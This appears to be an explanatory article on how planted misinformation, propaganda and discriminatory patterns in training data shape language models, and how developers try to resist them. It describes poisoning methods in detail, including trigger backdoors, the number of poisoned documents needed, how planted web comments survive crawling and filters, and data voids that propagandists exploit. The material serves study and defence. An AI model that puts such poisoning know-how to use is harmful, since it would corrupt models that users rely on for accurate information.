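# Training generative models to resist planted misinformation and discriminatory patterns in their data

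## What it means for a model to resist its training data

Generative models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of examples to produce text, images or other material. Language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that their developers gather from the public web. Some of that text is false or prejudiced, and people planted some of it in the hope that a model would learn from it. Researchers who study resistance to training data look for ways to train a model on such text without it repeating the falsehoods or treating people unfairly.

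Nobody can check the training data by hand. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that efficiently training a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may take 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 60,000 years to read that much.

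### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the next-token loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a document, say "The capital of France is", and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token a little more likely. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

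The quantity that training reduces is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out the standard formula, a sum over every token of every document:

L = −Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. If a document gives Berlin as the capital of France, the loss on that document falls as the model makes "Berlin" more probable. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that approximately minimizing the loss yields a model whose output, over a window of fixed length, no recurrent neural network of bounded size can distinguish from the training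 data. This guarantee covers only resemblance to the data, so it holds for a corpus full of errors as well as for a clean one.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers, often with the same loss as pretraining. Developers may also replace that loss with a reward, such as a score for answers that human raters prefer, and this is usually where they explicitly add a preference for accuracy or fairness. A third kind of training, continual pretraining, trains a finished model further on next-token prediction with new documents, so the model learns from any flaws in those documents just as it did in its original pretraining.

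### Eight documents against two

Suppose ten documents are identical except for one answer. Eight give the true answer and two give the same false one. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the false answer, with the remaining 1 − q on the true one. The average loss at that point in the text is

L(q) = −0.8 ln(1 − q) − 0.2 ln q

| Probability of the false answer (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
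| 0 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/(1 − q) = 0.2/q, so q = 0.2. A model that is 99 percent confident in the truth does much worse by this measure than one that gives the falsehood a 20 percent probability. A model that is completely confident in the truth does worst, because it gives zero probability to what two of the documents say.

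*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that when training reaches a minimum of the loss, a model's probabilities should roughly match the frequencies in the data, a property called calibration. Otherwise, scaling the model's more confident predictions up or down would lower the loss further. The paper reprints measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The 0.2 in the example therefore describes the target of pretraining, and a finished chatbot may well behave differently.

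What a user sees also depends on how the system picks its answers. If it samples according to the probabilities, the falsehood appears about one time in five. If it always picks the most likely answer, the falsehood never appears, and a tester who looks only at answers will miss it.

Scattered errors can also mislead a tester, because a model that merely copies frequencies will pass a head-to-head test without preferring truth, as Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Suppose five documents state the truth and five each state a different falsehood. A model that matches these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each falsehood 0.1, so the truth easily beats every rival even though half the documents are wrong. Someone who plants misinformation has an obvious reason to repeat one false claim rather than scatter different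 ones.

The example assumes that the documents are otherwise identical, but real documents differ. If both false documents come from pages full of conspiracy theories, the loss can drop below 0.50, because the model can assign the falsehood a high probability on such pages and a low probability elsewhere. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates this reduction in a toy setting. Each training example stated two facts, with both answers correct or both drawn at random. A model that infers the type of example from the first fact lowers its loss on the second, and when there are very many possible answers, the reduction equals the binary entropy of the share of true examples. For a share of 80 percent the reduction is 0.50, which matches the minimum in the table because both figures measure the loss caused by uncertainty about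 which kind of document it is.

It is less certain that real text works this way. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in labelled news articles, two event mentions in the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But "false" there means that the article presents the event as not having happened, which is a loose stand-in for misinformation. In the toy setting, "truth" means the answer that is frequent in the data for a given subject, so a falsehood that outnumbered the correct answer would count as true.

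Some of a model's false answers come from falsehoods in its training data, and others have different causes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a set of test questions built around popular misconceptions, used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training distribution. They contrasted it with a failure to learn, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). Kalai and colleagues show that even training on an error-free corpus leads to invented facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Learning the data better makes mistakes like the multiplication rarer but imitative falsehoods more likely, so imitative falsehoods are the errors a model has to resist.

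### Poisoning, with and without a trigger

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model does. According to NIST, the earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The EU AI Act requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate a training set.

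Researchers do not use the word "poisoning" consistently. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers restrict it to tampering with data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. They call the latter "model poisoning". It is a different problem because the attacker controls the training and the victim receives a finished model, whereas in data poisoning the victim runs an untampered training procedure on tampered data.

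Much of the literature concerns attacks with a trigger, a phrase or feature in the prompt that activates the poisoned behaviour. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the poisoning. Planted misinformation usually needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the topic may get the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, define their subject as false content that enters during training and affects later answers without an activation cue in the prompt.

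One case comes from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts in January 2020 falsely claimed that 183 arsonists had been arrested in New South Wales. The number came from an update in which police reported that 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, including 24 who were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

A trigger is a foreign element, so a defender can at least look for something that does not belong. A planted sentence about arson arrests is harder to find because it looks like any other sentence on the subject. However, a tester who knows which claim to worry about can ask the model about it, whereas an unknown trigger is hard to guess.

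Some bad material was in the data before anyone thought of attacking a model. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) notes that conspiracy theories grow up around news events with no adversary involved, though it also names state-backed influence campaigns and commercial content farms among those who try to shape what models learn. Public discussion interfaces on other people's web pages are one route for planted material into pretraining data, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

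The next-token loss is the same for a planted sentence and an honest mistake, but the distinction matters to a defender because an adversary acts deliberately. An adversary can pick a topic on which little else has been written (Ferentinos and colleagues call this a data void), repeat one version of the claim, and change the wording once a defence becomes known. Inherited errors and prejudices do not adapt, though there may be far more of them, spread over otherwise good sources. A model's success against a fixed list of old misconceptions is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an adversary who has studied the defence.

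### False claims and discriminatory patterns

A false claim can in principle be checked against something outside the corpus, such as the police statement in the case of the arson story, though checking may be slow or expensive and some questions have no settled answer yet.

A discriminatory pattern is a regularity in the data that leads a model to treat people worse because of the group they belong to. Some of these patterns are false claims, such as an invented story about crimes by an ethnic minority, and a fact-checker can deal with those. Others come from skewed collection, where a corpus mentions one group mostly in negative contexts. The patterns that are hardest to deal with are accurate. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) recovered human prejudices from large bodies of text. They described some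 of the associations they found as "simply veridical" because these reflected the actual distribution of men and women across careers.

The earlier arithmetic applies here too. If eight of ten nurses in the training documents are women, the loss is lowest when the model expects "she" for a nurse with probability 0.8. Every one of the ten documents may be correct, and a fact-checker would leave all of them in. The harm comes later, when a model gives a man's application for a nursing job a lower score, or writes every nurse in a textbook as a woman. (Accurate records can also mislead about the people in them, as arrest records do when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.)

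Fact-checking cannot remove a discriminatory pattern such as the link between nursing and women. The training program treats that link the same way it treats the link between smoking and lung cancer, as a regularity that helps prediction. Somebody has to decide which of these links a model may use and for what. That decision depends on a view about how people ought to be treated, and people disagree about that more than they do about factual questions such as the number of arson charges in New South Wales.

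### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Resisting the arson story could mean that the model never learns it. The model would then behave as if its training data had lacked the posts, and q in the worked example would fall to about zero. But it would also be unable to recognise the story when a user brings it up, or to explain what is wrong with it.

The developer could instead want the model to learn that the story is a false claim people make. Such a model answers 24 when asked how many people police charged over deliberately lit fires, and describes the posts when asked what rumours circulated that summer. No single value of q captures this behaviour, because the probability of the false figure should be close to zero after a neutral question and high after words like "a widely shared post claimed that".

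The developer might instead settle for a model that knows the claim but does not assert it or act on it. Lin and colleagues defined truthfulness in roughly this way, counting an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. By that standard, a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately. They did not address what a model "knows" because the interpretability methods of the time could not determine it.

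When other software relies on a model's answers, resisting a planted claim means neither asserting it nor acting on it. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule turns a model's yes-or-no answers into a choice, and found that a correct answer to a direct question does not guarantee a correct choice. Assertion and action therefore need separate tests.

Confusing these goals leads to bad evaluations. If a developer deletes every mention of a rumour from the training data and then marks the model down for being unable to describe it, they have recorded a success as a failure. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model never learned a claim because it declines to discuss it, and to count this as a success.

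The goals do not all suit discriminatory patterns equally well. A model that never learned that most nurses are women would lack a true and sometimes useful fact, and a model with no knowledge of ethnic stereotypes would be poor at spotting them in a job advertisement. When a pattern is accurate, developers will usually want the model to keep the knowledge but not use it against individuals.

The main families of defence pursue different goals:

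- Screening documents before training aims at a model that never learns the claim.
- Source tags, which are text attached to a document to show where it came from, aim at a model that learns the claim as something a particular kind of source says.
- Training on labelled falsehoods, where the developer includes a false claim on purpose and marks it as false, aims at a model that can recognise the claim and reject it.
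- Rebalancing, for example by adding copies of texts with the group swapped, aims at a model that never learns to tie a trait or occupation to one group.
- Fine-tuning on chosen answers, or with rewards for accurate and fair ones, aims at a model that may know the claim or the stereotype but does not assert it or act on it.
- Limiting the influence of suspect examples, for instance by training several models and letting them vote, aims at a system that never picks up what only a few documents support.
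- Unlearning aims to bring an already trained model back to where it would have been had it never learned the claim.

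## How planted falsehoods reach a training set and how many are needed

Most pretraining text comes from web pages. A crawler downloads the pages, another program extracts the readable text from their code, and filters discard most of that text. Many developers skip the downloading and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A planted sentence has to get through all these stages before a model can learn from it, and whoever posted it has very little control over what happens next.

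### From web page to corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted text reaches a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that an outsider can put text on a given page, that the text survives crawling and extraction, and that the page then passes the filters. They tested it on public comments, using archived copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They replaced the comments with short planted questions and answers, then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining corpus.

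Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 pages in their sample. Extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted ones, and 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained planted text passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent

The filters account for most of the loss. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of the pages that remained.

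Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13 percent with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more of the data than all of Wikipedia does. The comparison is loose because the comment figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's is a share of the finished corpus. If the filters discard ordinary pages at a similar rate, poisoned pages would make up more than 0.13 percent of what remains. But the estimate also assumes that somebody posts on every page with comments. In a separate count, only about 23 percent of such pages had a form that accepted posts without an account, and including only those lowers the figure to roughly 0.03 percent. A poisoned "document" here is also a whole page with a few dozen planted words in it, so the poison rate would be far lower by tokens than by documents.

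Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score the whole page, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. That would also explain why survival did not significantly improve when the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had got through.

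Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Nearly all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction cannot read.

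Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent of documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7 percent, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Rewriting therefore works well against the odd-looking text that many trigger attacks need but poorly against planted misinformation, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim.

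These numbers come from one set of filters, which keeps only English. Graf and colleagues suggest that planted text may more easily saturate languages with less writing online. Production crawlers may behave differently, and some websites block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not show.

### What the planted text does to a model

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether poison in pretraining outlasts later training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. One of their four attacks, which had no trigger, taught the model to favour one side in 50 comparisons of products and 50 of facts. In the factual comparisons, the favoured side was always wrong. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data, first on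 good answers and then on human preferences. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, and one 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California.

A poison rate of 0.1 percent would amount to 11 billion tokens in a corpus of 11 trillion, the size NIST cites. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower rates and found an effect that survived fine-tuning at 0.001 percent of tokens, but only for an attack in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish. They did not test false beliefs at those rates.

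Graf and colleagues trained five sizes of model on ordinary web text with planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted passages did so a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted passages added at three poison rates (the planted share of training tokens), and how many remained at the highest rate after fine-tuning on instructions (instruction tuning).

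| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

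Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. In the two largest, at most about a fifth was left at any poison rate. Most of these runs used planted text laid out like a chat transcript. Plain text without such labels, which looks more like a real comment, shifted the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points, and instruction tuning erased the shift completely. (With 20 test items for each pair of companies, a difference of a point or two means little.)

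This trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted in models several times the size of the largest one here. Those models also differed in their fine-tuning data and their ratio of poison to parameters, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

The table also suggests that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate a larger model received more planted text. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.1 percent received about 2.6 million planted tokens, and its score rose by 18.6 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent received about 2.8 million, and its score rose by 17.6, so having roughly ten times as much clean text made almost no difference. At a tenth of those rates, the two models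 received about 260,000 and 284,000 planted tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1. But the clean text had little influence on these preferences either way, as the near-even scores of the clean models show.

### Why 250 documents is not a general answer

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the others on half or double that. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and never succeeded with 100 in their tests. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens,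 which is 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. In another experiment, a trigger switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining attacks survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. They also leave open whether other kinds of behaviour need more poisoned documents.

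There is good reason to think that planting a false fact takes more poisoned documents as the training set grows, because the false fact usually has to compete with true statements about the same thing. A trigger phrase is rare, ideally absent from the rest of the corpus, so the model only sees it followed by the text in the poisoned documents, and adding a trillion tokens of clean text doesn't change that.

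The counting in the earlier example, with eight true documents and two false ones, makes the difference plain. If n documents state a falsehood and m otherwise identical documents state the truth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the falsehood a probability of

q = n / (n + m)

With a trigger, no documents contradict the planted ones, so m is zero and q is 1, however large the corpus. If 250 documents plant a false fact without a trigger and a million state the truth, q is about 0.00025. It rises to 0.2 if only a thousand documents state the truth, and to 0.98 if only five do. For a widely covered fact, m also grows with the corpus, so an attacker has to plant more documents to keep q the same. Real training departs from simple counting in several ways, but the formula shows why the number of documents needed to plant a falsehood about the capital of France differs from the number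 needed for a minor incident in a small town.

Alber, Oermann and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that they had poisoned the Pile, a popular training corpus, with AI-generated medical misinformation. Replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training tokens significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where Oermann's team works. The usual open-source medical benchmarks did not reveal any problem with the poisoned models. Comparing the models' output with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

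This attack needed no trigger, so small poison rates can matter for false facts too. But the team aimed its misinformation at chosen medical topics, and a tiny part of a corpus can be a large part of its text about one drug or procedure. For planted misinformation, the poisoned share of the text on a topic is probably a better guide to the danger than the overall poison rate or a fixed number of documents.

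### Campaigns in the archives

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, provides evidence that real propaganda has reached training data. It focused on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have used AI tools to publish millions of items. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

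Common Crawl releases roughly two billion pages a month, so all 40,000 Pravda pages would have made up only 0.002 percent of a single release, and a developer's filters might still have removed most of them. DFRLab nevertheless expects that they will almost certainly skew future models. It could not test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as support without mentioning that the result concerned a trigger. Its forecast is most believable for stories that hardly anyone except Pravda covers.

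DFRLab could test the model itself for traces of older material. It entered the first sentence of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test found nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

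Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names. Most of this content stayed out of the training data for the same reason as the advertisements. The pages load their text through scripts, so the crawler saved them without it. Some press releases on Glassbridge sites did not depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce one of them nearly verbatim.

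The RT result shows that the model memorised the article from its training data, but not that it would repeat the story in answer to a neutral question about laboratories in Ukraine. The most likely continuation of an RT article's opening is the rest of that article.

Other people poison data in protest against the AI industry. A project called Poison Fountain urges website owners to direct AI crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reports that a source told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. They aim to make models worse in general rather than to teach a model a particular falsehood.

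SC Media reports that research on the practicality of poisoning inspired the project. But the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model gives the project little support, because the models in that experiment behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent. Damaging a model's answers in general would presumably take far more text, especially if the errors are scattered and don't support one another.

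### Training and web search

Many press reports of "poisoned" chatbots have little to do with training. When a chatbot has web search, its software copies passages from web pages into the prompt before the model writes an answer, and the model's parameters don't change. A new web page can change answers this way within hours, and DFRLab points out that an operator can stop it by blocking the site. A falsehood learned in training stays in the parameters after the page is gone.

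In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a technology journalist who posted a made-up ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist's own name first. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, because 24 hours is far too short for a new round of pretraining. There was also no competing account, because the championship behind the ranking did not exist.

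A larger test, by the British think tank Demos, used material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos asked five models about 50 of the group's claims in English, French and German. In 16.6 percent of the answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, distinguishes this kind of manipulation from attacks on training data in *AI Manipulation*,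 because it works through the live web and does not change the model.

Finished chatbots with search have done better in some tests. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard asked the questions in mid-July, so many of the stories were probably too new for the models to have learned from training. The result therefore mainly reflects how the chatbots handle search results, and does not show that pretraining resists the same campaigns.

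NewsGuard had earlier reported a much higher figure, finding in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of their answers. It warned that the network was trying to plant its claims in training data and search results, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not released all its questions, had relied on obscure ones designed to bypass safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

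Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit from Britain and Switzerland, repeatedly asking four chatbots 13 questions and collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the disinformation. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the citation to support a false claim. Nearly all of the 34 answered narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that the problem comes mainly from data voids, where good coverage is scarce, and less from deliberate seeding. Their remedies include more reliable reporting on neglected subjects and warnings when a search runs into a data void.

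Their evidence is fairly strong that Pravda does not sway chatbots on well-covered topics, but it is weaker evidence that seeding does not work. They reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But planted text should have most of its effect where there is little true text to compete with it, so successful grooming would also produce the pattern they found. A propagandist can also look for these gaps, known as data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) says hostile states may already be doing so. Lawfare likewise attributes some chatbot failures to accidental exposure to widely copied stories and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

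The audit also cannot show what the models had learned in training. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that all four chatbots had built-in web search and controlled when it ran.

Scarce coverage can be a problem in training even when nobody sets out to deceive a model. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think the Chinese government's control of the media has given it some influence over the answers. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that models may do much better on such questions once fact-checking articles enter their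 training data.

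## What ordinary training does with contradictory claims

The calculation with eight true documents and two false ones assumed that a model matches the frequencies in its data. Trained models often seem to do better, answering correctly on subjects where the web contains many wrong answers. Training itself may favour the truth, for instance because true statements are consistent with each other and easier to learn. If so, a developer could rely on the next-token loss for some of the resistance to planted misinformation.

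### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov tested this idea by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, such as factoring an expression or solving an equation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets, each wrong solution contained a random error. In others, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The right and wrong solutions had the same format and were equally common, so neither format nor frequency could lead a model to favour the right ones.

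The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution]

P is the probability the model assigns to a whole solution, and the sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written for that problem. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50 percent.

The sum matters because an error can take many forms. If a frequency-matching model has not learned which of five possible wrong solutions the training set contained, it assigns 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.1 to each wrong one, as in the earlier example with five different falsehoods. The share is then 50 percent, but comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. With a single false rule there is only one wrong solution, so both calculations give 50 percent.

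The one-against-one comparison is standard in research on contradictory data, and the first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on it. The correct solution won 47 percent of comparisons against a single false rule and 79 percent when two false rules were assigned to problems at random. Its share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdrew the argument that the higher win rate was strong evidence that training filters out unpredictable errors, along with the claim that training filters a falsehood more strongly the longer it takes to describe. Krestnikov still calls truth a "compression artifact" in the title, but now presents compression only as an interpretation of the results.

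The table gives the correct solution's share in percent. In the third column, the only wrong solution included in the calculation is the one that was in the training set.

| Parameters | Scattered errors, all possible errors counted | Scattered errors, one error counted | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
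| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 |

The largest of these models favoured the correct solution over scattered errors, but only by nine points, compared with the nearly 28 that the usual comparison would suggest. A differently constructed set of problems gave almost the same figure, 59.4 percent. Small models spread some probability over wrong solutions they never saw, so the smaller models' low numbers are not good evidence that they favoured falsehoods. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions gave them 64.1 percent, while an 86-million-parameter model gave them 99.7 percent.

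The correct solution had no advantage over one consistent false rule at any size. The shares fell a little below 50 percent because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average, and a model tends to give shorter text a higher probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

Models did favor the correct solution over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. They favored the correct solution 55.6 percent of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear which consistent errors training will resist.

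Larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, were trained on errors that varied with the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn which error to expect. The correct solution's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent, compared with 54 to 57 percent when the errors were random. This suggests that the truth loses its small advantage once errors become predictable, but it is weaker evidence that models are pulled towards falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held 65 percent against the wrong solution that fit the pattern, and much of the remaining probability was on other errors, so the models may just have been less sure of their arithmetic.

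### From arithmetic to news

A coordinated campaign resembles the single false rule because it repeats one version of a claim, such as the figure of 183 arrests in the posts about the Australian bushfires. A model can learn to predict that number after a question about arson. People also copy honest mistakes from one another, so the danger is not limited to deliberate campaigns.

Mathematics is an imperfect comparison for news, and in some ways its results look optimistic. Correct arithmetic follows rules, so every correct solution helps a model work out others. But a model can't calculate from the rest of a corpus that police charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, so it has to learn the number from documents that state it. The nine-point advantage over scattered errors may therefore be smaller, or absent, for isolated facts.

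On the other hand, news reports contain clues that the experiment deliberately removed, such as writing style and the other claims on the page. Real events are also recorded in many documents, so a false story about arrests conflicts with court records and later reporting, whereas the false algebra was consistent within each type of problem.

In one test on ordinary prose, Krestnikov used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. For the consistent condition, Krestnikov replaced names according to a fixed list, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons. This extends the result for consistent errors beyond mathematics, though swapping names everywhere produces a more orderly set of falsehoods than a real campaign could. The matching test with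 random names has no clear interpretation because there are too many possible wrong paragraphs to add up.

### Overwriting what a model already knows

These models were trained on the true and false claims together, with no earlier training on either. Developers also update finished models through continual pretraining. A model already trained on thousands of statements that Paris is the capital of France might be expected to resist a few that name Marseille.

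Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible falsehood, such as Marseille for Paris or a tiger for the cheetah as the fastest animal. They wrote each version in several styles, including news reports, encyclopedia entries and social media posts. They then trained the models for about 12,000 steps on only these texts, of which 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent stated the falsehood.

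When 10 percent of the texts were poisoned, 5 to 9 percent of the models' answers gave the planted falsehood. With half the texts poisoned, the share rose to 27 to 33 percent, and at 90 and 100 percent it was above 55 percent for every model size, with a peak of about 64 percent in the largest. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for poison rates from 50 to 100 percent, which does not match the detailed results.) The share of answers that gave neither version stayed mostly between 25 and 35 percent, so the poison replaced correct answers with false ones more than it made the models uncertain.

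Among the clear answers, the share that were false roughly matched the share of false claims in the new text. In one run at a poison rate of 10 percent, 8 percent of answers were false and 64 percent were correct, so about one clear answer in nine was false. At a poison rate of 50 percent, between 36 and 51 percent of the clear answers were false. The models' original pretraining seems to have had surprisingly little effect, probably because continual pretraining lowers the loss only on the new documents. The old statements about Paris no longer affect the training unless the developer includes some of them again.

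This was an extreme test, since no developer would update a model on 52 facts alone. The training also damaged the models in ways that had little to do with belief. Early on, one model defended a false answer coherently, explaining that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus", but later outputs often broke down into repetition. Churina and colleagues blame the falsehoods for a large drop on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but their control casts doubt on this. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 12 to 16 points on average after poisoned training and 15 to 17 after the same amount of training on true text. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, barely changed, so it would not have revealed the new errors.

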